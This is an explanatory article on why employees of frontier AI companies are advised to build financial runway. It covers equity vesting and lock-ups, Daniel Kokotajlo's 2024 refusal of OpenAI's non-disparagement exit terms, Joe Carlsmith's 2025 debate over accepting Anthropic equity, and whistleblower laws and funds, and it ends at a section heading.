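# Keeping Financial Runway So AI Lab Staff Can Quit or Speak Out on Principle

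## What lab staff stand to lose by leaving, and the advice to keep savings

Financial runway is how long a person can cover their living costs from savings without a salary. Career advisers concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence urge people who work at frontier AI companies (the firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable AI models) to keep enough runway to afford to resign. An employee who comes to believe that the company is doing something reckless may want to leave or to say so in public. That will be harder to do, and perhaps harder even to think about clearly, if most of their money depends on staying or on the company's goodwill.

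Lab staff who leave stand to lose mostly equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to their value, which they receive as part of their pay. Three people have faced the choice publicly, with different kinds of equity at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. Joe Carlsmith had to decide in 2025 whether to take Anthropic equity at all. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 before his shares had vested, that is, before he had earned them. The rules that determine what each of them stood to lose are common in the technology industry but unfamiliar outside it.

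### From grant to vested shares

In an equity grant, the company promises a new employee a certain number of shares, which vest, or become the employee's, in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves normally keeps the vested shares, and the unvested ones go back to the company. Many grants also have a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests.

The usual American start-up grant vests over four years with a one-year cliff, meaning that none of it vests until the end of the first year. Someone with a grant of 48,000 shares who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. At twelve months they would have 12,000 shares, and another 1,000 would vest each month after that. Companies often add new grants, each with its own schedule, so a long-serving employee nearly always has unvested shares to lose. People call this kind of pay "golden handcuffs".

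The grant is usually either stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a price fixed on the day of the grant, and it is worth the difference between that price and the current one. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share, free of charge, once certain conditions are met. Staff who leave with vested options must pay for the shares if they want to keep them, and many plans give them only a few months to do so, so options can reduce their savings before adding to them.

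Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 showed how much money its staff could have at stake. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), counted about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the company's final prospectus. At the offer price of $83, these total $232.5 billion, an average of roughly $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, estimated that at least 400 early hires held equity worth $100 million or more.

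The average does not subtract what option holders must pay for their shares. People who joined when the company was small pull it upwards, and a recent hire may have a small fraction of it. Outstanding awards normally include both vested and unvested portions, so the total does not show what anyone would forfeit by resigning. It also values several years of awards at one day's price, so comparing it with a single year's salary would exaggerate how much of that year's compensation came as shares.

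### Why vested equity is not yet runway

Staff can't spend the value of their vested shares until they find a buyer. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company can restrict who may hold them. Six months before Anthropic's listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) that the company did not allow special purpose vehicles, funds that investors set up to hold a single company's stock, to buy its shares. Many of these funds claimed to hold shares anyway, and Axios doubted that the company would do much to stop them. Staff who want to sell with the company's approval usually wait for a tender offer, an arranged opportunity to sell some of their shares. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing.

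Andrew Ho is an example of someone who missed these occasions. Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company selling training data to AI labs. Roytburg (2026), in *I'm just stuck*, reported that Ho held about $700,000 in vested OpenAI shares and could not legally sell any until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. "It's this huge proportion of my net worth," Ho said. He advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they were eligible, because he thought the price might well halve after a listing and doubted that it would double. He was giving investment advice rather than advice about conscience, but anyone who followed it would also have ended up with more financial runway.

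Ho had vested shares after only eight months, so he cannot have faced a full one-year cliff, and the conventional vesting schedule is a poor guide to what a given OpenAI employee has earned. The shares were his whether he stayed or left, so they gave him no reason to stay, and he did leave. But because he could not sell them, they did not provide money to live on while he built something new.

The waiting period he mentioned is a lock-up, an agreement that bars insiders from selling shares for some time after a company lists, often about six months. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and Dina (2026), in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff,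 consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could be sold that day. Up to 303 million more can be sold from each of 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027, then 353 million from each of 19 January and 2 February. A further 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its 2026 results, with more releases over the following year. MarketWatch does not separate staff from other holders in the later releases, so the percentage of shares an individual employee can sell at each stage cannot be calculated from its figures.

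The 315 million first-day shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Many people at Anthropic could therefore have sold some equity for cash on 19 November, and for those who did, lack of money may no longer be much of an obstacle to leaving. The value of their remaining holdings still depended on the market. The stock opened at $111.50 on the Thursday and closed at $88.30 on the Friday, about a fifth lower, and has moved in both directions since. *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, published in The Information, pointed to Cerebras, an AI chipmaker whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its own listing, so that employees who held on lost money. A prudent person would leave locked-up shares out of their runway or count them at a steep discount.

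### What 80,000 Hours advises

The best-known statement of the advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do good. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) takes no general position for or against such jobs, but it lists ways to limit the harm of taking one. One of these is "Be ready to quit." The guide advises staff to avoid "a financial or psychological situation where it's just going to be really hard" to move to work more clearly aimed at doing good, if that turns out to be the right choice. It also advises them to keep asking themselves whether they could make the move and whether their present decisions are making it harder. It adds, "This also means keeping financial resources and intellectual influences outside the company."

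Read literally, the advice in the last sentence requires more than thrift, because an employee can spend very little and still have nearly everything they own in the company's shares, as Ho's case suggests. An employee could follow it by selling vested equity when the rules allow and putting the proceeds somewhere else, but not by merely holding a large number of shares.

The passage does not mention unvested equity, but 80,000 Hours comes close in a different part of the guide, on the drawbacks these jobs can have for a later career. It says that pay is often high enough to make leaving difficult, that compensation often rewards staying "at least for the first few years", and that some people therefore stay longer than they think they should. This describes vesting without using the word, and the guide does not give the number of people affected. The recommended savings only partly address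 the problem, because money held outside the company helps with bills after a resignation but does not recover the shares that would have vested the next year.

The central advice in 80,000 Hours' guide predates the news, in May 2024, that OpenAI had been using departing employees' equity to press them into agreements not to criticise the company. The rewritten guide mentions that episode, but the June 2023 version already told readers to "Be ready to switch" and warned them, in almost the same words as the later one, against a financial or psychological situation that would make switching hard. The 2023 version also said that people who were not financially or psychologically prepared to leave should probably not work at an AI lab, and that everybody, whatever their career, should try to build "at least 6-12 months of financial runway", a figure the later version omits.

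The rewrite changed "switch" to "quit" and added the sentence about keeping resources outside the company and the paragraph on golden handcuffs. It also listed a new drawback, that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risks. So the advice to be able to leave predates the OpenAI affair by about a year, but the explicit concern about pay as a source of pressure came afterwards.

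The general case for savings is older and at first had little to do with AI companies. Within effective altruism, the movement to which 80,000 Hours belongs, some people had argued that newcomers should build up savings before giving away a large part of their income. Without savings, it is hard to leave a terrible job, retrain, or start a project, and in a crisis a person has to rely on friends who may be equally stretched. They considered six to twelve months of savings too little and recommended enough to live comfortably for twelve to thirty-six months. The argument applies easily to a lab employee with doubts about their employer. But the people who made it were thinking about modest incomes and sudden opportunities, and it doesn't address a job in which each additional month pays more than most people earn in a year.

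### Being able to leave, and what leaving costs

In a hypothetical example, an employee has $480,000 in liquid savings (money they can spend now) and $3 million of unvested equity that will vest evenly over the next 36 months. The example ignores tax and assumes a constant share price.

| | Spending $12,000 a month | Spending $24,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid savings | $480,000 | $480,000 |
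| Runway after leaving | 40 months | 20 months |
| Unvested equity lost by leaving now | $3 million | $3 million |
| The same loss, per month of vesting | about $83,000 | about $83,000 |

Halving the spending doubles the runway but doesn't change the last two rows. Both versions of this employee comfortably pass the 2023 test of six to twelve months. Either could resign tomorrow and take well over a year to find other work, but would give up $3 million on top of the salary. If the employee also had $700,000 in vested shares under a lock-up, as Ho did, the table would not change until they could sell.

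The amount an employee would lose by leaving changes for reasons that have little to do with their living expenses. It falls as equity vests, so someone who starts with $3 million in unvested equity has $2 million left to lose after $1 million vests in the first year. It rises with a new grant or a higher share price. If the company's valuation doubled before any of the equity vested, the employee would lose $6 million by leaving instead of $3 million, even if their savings and rent stayed the same.

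The financial loss also depends on where the employee goes next. A rival lab might replace much of the lost equity with its own grant, so the employee would lose only the difference. But people who resign on principle often want to leave frontier development altogether, and their loss is likely to be large. 80,000 Hours recommends government AI institutes as one alternative but notes that they cannot match what the companies pay.

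Living modestly may make it easier to give up the money by leaving, since a person content with $12,000 a month has less use for another $3 million than a person with a large mortgage and school fees. This is probably the best reason to keep spending down once the savings are adequate. But it works less well for some of the people the advice is meant for. Employees who intend to give most of their equity away still have uses for the money after their own needs are met. If they forgo $3 million, the causes they care about get $3 million less, however frugally they live.

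The distinction between how long staff can live on their savings and how much they would lose by leaving matters more at Anthropic now that its staff can sell their stock. An employee who sold $1.2 million of stock on the first day of trading and lives on $12,000 a month has, before tax, added 100 months to their runway. If the share price were unchanged, they would still forfeit as much unvested equity by leaving as they would have the day before.

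## Daniel Kokotajlo and the OpenAI exit agreement, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they would keep their vested equity only if they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed that refusing would cost his family most of what it owned.

### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI staff held their equity as units in Aestas Management Company, a holding company. Under the exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned, their units stopped vesting on their last day, and they had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units.

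A release of claims is a promise not to sue. Employers often pay extra severance for one, but all OpenAI offered in return was permission for employees to keep units they had already earned.

The release also contained a non-disparagement agreement, which barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The agreement had no end date and no exception for true criticism. A confidentiality agreement covers only private information, but someone who used only newspaper reports to argue that OpenAI was reckless could still break the non-disparagement term.

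Another paragraph required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Piper (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, her first Vox report on the subject, that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. The published release is slightly narrower, since it protects the "terms", but a former employee who could not mention the terms could hardly explain their silence. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed the agreement.

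If a former employee signed and later broke the agreement, OpenAI could still take back their equity units and recover its legal costs. The release let former employees file charges with government agencies and give those agencies information, but they waived any money they might receive as a result.

The letter mentioned 60 days, but the release expired after seven. Vox reported in a second article on 22 May that OpenAI had held two former employees to the seven-day deadline. When one asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative refused. Another representative told the other employee that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

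After one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". That would have left him no practical way to turn his units into money. The holding company's incorporation papers, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had signed in April 2023, gave the company complete discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero. Most former employees gave in to the pressure, according to Vox.

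### From the resignation to OpenAI's reversal

Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting for its governance and safety teams. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally at least as capable as people. His April posts did not mention the exit agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders with concerns.

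In a reply to another user on 11 May, Kokotajlo disclosed that the equity was hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He meant that, of every $100 the family had before, it had given up $85 and kept $15. Press estimates later put the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would leave the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

Piper's first report came out on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to AIWI, which cites a later interview with Piper. An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

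Altman apologised the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, adding that he had not known about the provision. The documents in the second Vox report made this hard to accept, because his signature was on the incorporation papers and the signatures of two other senior executives were on the exit letter and the release. One of them, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

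OpenAI then announced that it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former staff from terms they had already agreed to, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. It told former employees in a memo, which AIWI quotes, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the papers.

Kokotajlo risked his equity but, according to OpenAI, did not lose it. Some reports say he surrendered or forfeited it, which is what he believed when he wrote his comment. If his last day was in April, the 60 days had not run out when Altman posted his apology. The memo did not settle whether OpenAI could shut critics out of tender offers. Piper wanted a commitment that it never would, but the company told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of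 where they work" and that it did not expect this to change.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the release, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined the company still applied, and he described himself as "still not completely free to speak". He did keep the right to give his opinion. In June he told The New York Times that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI, a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The remark contains no trade secret, but the release would have forbidden remarks like it.

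### What the family could afford to lose

OpenAI was threatening equity its staff had already earned, so an employee who had avoided depending on unvested equity would have faced the same demand as everyone else. Selling earlier would have helped more, because the release set conditions on units a person still held when they left. Money from units they had already sold and moved elsewhere should have been out of reach. This is a good argument for 80,000 Hours' advice to keep financial resources outside the company. Kokotajlo and his family still had most of their wealth in OpenAI units, though he may not have had the chance to sell earlier.

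It mattered that Kokotajlo's family could live without the equity. He ended the comment in which he estimated the loss by writing, "But we are doing fine, please don't worry about us." If the family had $300,000 left and spent $12,000 a month, the money would last 25 months, well within the range advisers recommend. But he did not describe the family's spending, and some of its remaining wealth may have been in a house or a pension. It is also unclear how much the savings explain his decision, since some of the people who signed may have been richer than he was. His case shows that a family with modest savings can refuse a very large sum, but not how many more people would refuse if they had similar savings.

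Although Kokotajlo could bear the loss, he told the forum, "Yeah idk whether the sacrifice was worth it." He wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, but he did not yet know what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little. Another participant asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he might have done with the money.

One reply was that it very likely was, because a person who has signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a leadership or policy position in AI safety, and Kokotajlo had a decent chance of doing such work. Someone else objected that ordinary confidentiality agreements are harmless and common, but agreed that a secret promise not to criticise a company should disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence about it for approval.

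The refusal looks like a good decision in hindsight, since Kokotajlo kept the equity and many other former staff benefited from the reversal. AIWI cites a LessWrong post that put the number who may have signed at more than 500. He could not have counted on this outcome in April, because it depended on a determined reporter, former colleagues willing to give her documents, and a company that cared about the publicity. As far as he knew then, he was giving up nearly $2 million for the freedom to say things he had not yet thought of. The best argument for refusing is probably that a person can't easily regain that freedom later, when they have something to say. Whether this outweighs $2 million in donations depends on who is speaking and what they know, and his uncertainty about it seems reasonable.

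### Could rules and shared funds replace private savings?

A reasonable objection is that the public should not have to rely on individuals who are willing to risk most of what they own. Few people will do this, and those who do will tend to have savings. A rule or a common fund could protect a junior employee with student debt as well as a senior one with a paid-off house. The events of May 2024 lend this objection some support, because after OpenAI changed its policy, nobody needed savings to keep their vested units. But speaking out and resigning lead to several different losses, and existing measures cover some of them much better than others.

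OpenAI's reversal protects vested equity, but it was a company promise and did not change the law that had let OpenAI write such terms, a point AIWI takes from the legal publication Lawfare. In a later summary, AIWI found only five people publicly confirmed as released from their agreements. The true number could be far higher, since this counts only people who made their release known.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. AIWI reports no threat to vested shares at Anthropic. The change protects former staff from a legal claim for criticising the company. Neither company's promise gives people who resign their unvested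 equity.

Other developers have not gone as far. In the January 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to set up anonymous ways of reporting concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. These were only requests, so the letter did not itself cover any money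 staff lost by quitting or speaking out.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators. The exit release did allow staff to talk to agencies, but it also had them waive any money that resulted, which would have given them less reason to do so. AIWI knows of no public outcome. Even a successful complaint would have dealt only with the contracts, without repaying anyone for shares they gave up by leaving.

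#### Whistleblower laws

Laws are stronger because a company can't withdraw them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits retaliation against AI company staff who report certain dangers. Employees need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and courts can order an employer to stop retaliating while a case continues. But the threshold is high, because the law protects safety disclosures only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

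The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar of "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as before the Senate's health and labour committee. Congress had not passed it by 20 August 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its best chance of a vote was a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered in June. A rival House draft from Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own section on retaliation.

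Under Grassley's bill, an employee who proved retaliation could get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation and their legal costs. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want it to mention equity, because the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. This gap is serious for lab staff, since twice their lost pay may be much less than the value of the shares they would have earned had they not been dismissed.

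The bill would also have done little for Kokotajlo. It protects reports made inside the company, to regulators and law enforcement, or to Congress. He wanted to criticise OpenAI in public, and Gitau and colleagues say Congress should add protection for public disclosure. OpenAI had not dismissed him either. Laws against retaliation compensate people for what an employer does to them, but someone who resigns on principle loses their unvested equity under the ordinary terms of the grant.

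#### Grants and compensation

Several organisations help with the costs of whistleblowing. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* compares three funders, each of which decides case by case. It estimates that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. The upper figure would use up more than 16 months of runway for a person spending $12,000 a month.

| | Outside lawyers | Living costs during proceedings | Career change | Equity forgone by resigning |
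|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Yes | No | No | Not listed |
| Psst.org | Limited | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| The Signals Network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

LASST runs a fund specifically for AI safety cases. It pays for defence against retaliation and for advice before a person discloses anything, and whistleblowers need not prove financial need, according to AIWI's *LASST*. It is unclear whether the fund is still open. AIWI lists it as available, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive. These funders typically do not pay long-term living costs. A person who resigns, writes an essay about why and faces no legal dispute may not qualify for any living costs and would need their own savings.

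The proposal that came closest to replacing lost equity came from simeon_c, a LessWrong user, and prompted Kokotajlo's comment in May 2024. simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should give Kokotajlo money or public recognition, both to reward him and to encourage others not to sign. simeon_c thought repaying everything might be too much for the funders, but offered to try to raise a substantial part of it.

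Another participant in the thread thought the money would do more good funding a lawsuit. Taking back vested equity from people who refused to sign looked unlikely to survive a legal challenge, and a precedent would reassure every former employee, including those who never heard of a compensation fund. For vested equity, this was the better plan, since one successful case could protect hundreds of people. OpenAI reversed its policy within days, which removed the immediate need for a lawsuit or a fund.

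A lawsuit would not help employees recover unvested equity, because they agreed from the start to lose it if they left. Only a fund that paid people directly could replace it. If each person gave up $3 million, ten resignations would cost the fund $30 million. The fund would also have to work out which of the ten had resigned on principle and which had been planning to leave anyway.

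## Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic and the dispute over taking equity, 2025

Kokotajlo had to decide whether to risk shares he had already earned, but Joe Carlsmith faced the problem at the start of a job, when he had to decide whether to accept any.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, where he eventually led a team researching the effects of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He went because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

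Carlsmith expected money to affect his judgement in two ways. He might come to rely on the salary, and the equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt Anthropic's sales. He planned to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level where he would be "very financially comfortable" both with leaving Anthropic and with its equity losing value. He admitted that his incentives might still be distorted.

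80,000 Hours recommends being comfortable with leaving. It is harder to be comfortable with a fall in the share price, since Carlsmith would have to plan his housing, giving and later projects as if the equity might turn out to be worth little. He also settled in advance what he could say in public. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his own work there, but he can publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he could not write as he wanted, he would count that as a strong reason to leave.

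### Why savings do not remove a conflict of interest

Adam Scholl, another LessWrong user, asked in reply to the post, "Why do you feel comfortable taking equity?" He thought that anyone whose work includes judging an AI model should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude the model is unsafe to train or release.

Scholl (2024) had made the general argument a year earlier in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to raise the alarm would lose money by doing so. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and proposed that companies pay risk evaluators in cash.

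Runway does little about this. The employee in the earlier example had $480,000 in savings and $3 million in unvested equity. If they advise the company to delay a model and the delay lowers the share price by 10%, they lose $300,000, whether they spend $12,000 or $24,000 a month. Savings would help if they feared dismissal for giving the advice, but an employee who expects to stay still has a financial stake in the company's success.

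An evaluator paid only in cash has no stake in the share price, but still can't afford to resign if they spend their whole salary.

People who discussed Scholl's proposal raised several difficulties. One estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand employees would take another $600 million a year in cash. But Scholl's proposal covered only risk evaluators, and at the same rate 50 of them would cost about $30 million a year, which a leading lab could afford. The company would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and moving in and out of the role would become more awkward.

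Another commenter gave a reason to let evaluators keep equity. Colleagues may take evaluators more seriously when they recommend something that will cost them money, and may also trust people paid on the same terms as themselves. Someone replied that a company should act on an accurate estimate of risk regardless of what it cost the person who made it. The commenter agreed, but did not expect companies to work that well in practice. They still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

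### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting

Carlsmith accepted much of Scholl's criticism. He agreed that the conflict was real, that it was worst for the company's leaders, and that refusing equity would remove much of it, although a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But the equity was worth "enough that I don't turn it down casually". He could donate some of the money. He also wanted to have freedom later in his career, pay for his own projects, help his family, and perhaps have children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

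Wanting independence is a good reason to take some equity, because money from shares sold today can pay for independent work later. But it justifies only a limited amount. Spending $12,000 a month for 36 months comes to $432,000. Someone supporting children or paying for a research project would need more, but equity worth many times that amount needs a different justification.

Carlsmith also worried that if safety staff had to accept much lower pay than colleagues who make models more capable, good researchers who care about both safety and money would be more likely to choose capabilities jobs. This is a sound objection to asking safety staff to give up equity for nothing. It doesn't apply to Scholl's proposal if the company replaces the equity with cash of similar value, a version Carlsmith listed separately. However, an individual recruit who refuses shares can't make the company offer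 cash instead. Carlsmith was unsure which policy would be best overall.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity "for now", keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give it up later if he changed his mind. He noted that he would have a conflict of interest even before any shares vested, because he would gain by staying until they did.

Waiting will probably make the decision harder. Someone who turns down equity on joining gives up a sum they have never had. After two years at a growing company, they may have to give up several times as much, while taking advice from colleagues who hold the same shares. It would have been safer for Carlsmith to name in advance the events that would make him give up the equity, such as being put in charge of release decisions. But in November 2025 he knew little about his future role, and it was reasonable to want to learn more before giving up so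 much money.

### Whether people notice the effect of equity

Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's pretraining team, defended taking equity in the same discussion. He held some himself and did not think it affected his decisions much. He could not remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He thought social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley rather than San Francisco matters at least ten times as much as equity.

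Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no influence. Thomas agreed that outsiders had reason to suspect him. He listed things he thought did bias him, including having a secure, high-status job and enjoying being among people in the know, but still thought the value of his equity contributed only a tiny fraction of his bias.

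Jay Bailey's experience gives some support to the sceptic. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, he describes applying for several jobs, including one at a frontier AI company. He did not believe the money was influencing him, but as a precaution he promised himself and several people close to him that he would donate whatever the lab job paid above a less lucrative one. Almost at once he became much less interested in the lab job, although he had no offer, already had enough money and lived well below his means. He could detect the money's influence only by comparing how he felt with and without the promise.

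This is one person's account, and it concerns how attractive he found a job, not how good his judgement was once in it. Lower pay also makes a job less attractive for ordinary reasons. But the account shows that someone can sincerely believe he is indifferent to money and be wrong, which weakens Thomas's evidence from introspection. It leaves open whether equity matters more or less than colleagues do, and nobody in the discussion had measured the effect of either.

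Even if Thomas is right about the relative size of the two influences, people can act against both. Another participant concluded that staff should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them. Resisting those views takes continual effort. Refusing the equity takes only one decision, but a very expensive one, so the case for it depends on how much the equity distorts judgement and how much influence the employee has.

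Carlsmith may have more reason than most to refuse equity. One commenter cared more about his equity than Thomas's, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up needing the public to trust his judgement. Thomas agreed that the argument was stronger in Carlsmith's case. Others pointed out that a warning can be more convincing from someone who will lose money by it. That may be true among colleagues, who know how the warning would affect the share price. But the public often assumes that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so equity is likely to make an employee's warnings less credible outside the company.

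### What a donation pledge changes

Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity, the most Anthropic would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. He said that the terms vary from person to person, but that Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to 50% of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to 25%.

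The following example assumes that each employee holds shares worth $2 million and pledges the maximum, and that the company's contribution rises and falls with the share price. It ignores tax.

| | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Pledged | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Added by the company | $3 million | $500,000 |
| Total for charity | $4 million | $1 million |
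| Employee's own loss if the price falls 10% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Charities' loss if the price falls 10% | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The pledge halves what the early employee personally loses when the price falls. But it raises the total that depends on the price, including the money for charity, from $2 million to $5 million. An employee who cares a great deal about those charities may have more reason to want the company to succeed, and might find that wish harder to question because they can regard it as unselfish.

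Thomas acknowledged that pledged money is still a source of bias. He argued that his own shares add very little to it, because his colleagues will give far larger sums to causes he also supports. He thought that without any equity he would still have 99% of his altruistic reason to want Anthropic to do well. If so, refusing equity would remove his personal gain but almost none of his altruistic motive. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his co-founders had pledged most of their fortunes to address inequality. They have the same kind of motive, because how much they can give depends on what Anthropic is worth.

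Pledges can also reduce runway, since an employee can't live on shares promised to charity. When he described his pledge, Thomas had not yet been able to sell any shares. He believed that many colleagues who could sell earlier had used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, because the tax rules made this a powerful way to increase later donations. Charities will get much more if the share price rises, but in the meantime those colleagues have put money they could have lived on back into company stock.

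### Precautions short of refusing the job

A forum user named Jason replied to *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) by suggesting precautions for people who decide to work at a lab anyway. They could live far below their salary and save most of the difference, keep enough friends outside the company, and publicly name "red lines" at which they would leave. He was open to the possibility that none of this would work.

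Saving directly eases the fear of losing a salary. It reduces the conflict of interest from equity only if staff sell vested shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, which they can't do with unvested shares.

Bailey's promise limits his personal gain from the lab's higher pay, but it also limits how much he can save. If the lab paid $300,000 in cash and his alternative paid $150,000, he would give away the other $150,000 before tax and build runway no faster than in the lower-paid job. That suits Bailey, who already had enough runway. Someone with debts and no savings would do better to build up a fixed amount first and apply the promise to everything after that. Because the causes an employee donates to would still benefit from the lab's pay, a participant in a different LessWrong discussion proposed a harsher rule, under which employees would give everything above about $100,000 a year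 to a random, ineffective charity. Neither they nor any cause they care about would then gain from their staying. This would counter bias better than Bailey's rule, but it would waste a great deal of money.

Written conditions for quitting are meant to keep people from gradually shifting their own limits. One Anthropic employee wrote some down before joining and added others later. Among them, the employee would leave if the company abolished the trust that appoints most of its board and had no good replacement for it, if the company severely or wilfully broke its own safety policy, or if the employee lost trust in the leaders' integrity. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

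An outsider can check whether the trust still exists, but a severe breach of a policy that the company can revise is much harder to define. A critic pressed the employee for an example. Losing confidence in the leadership is a matter of judgement, and the conditions are supposed to protect the employee's judgement. Conditions probably work best when they name events that other people can observe, and when friends know about them and will ask. Bailey, for example, gave everyone permission to ask whether he was keeping his promise.

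If Thomas is right about the influence of colleagues, friends outside the company may matter more than any financial precaution. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views on AI. An OpenAI researcher proposed that safety staff at the labs pledge to do something similar and expose their reasoning to criticism from people outside the labs. Such friends can tell someone that their views have drifted, but that person would still need savings to live on after resigning.

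### Elmore's objection, and lab pay as a source of savings

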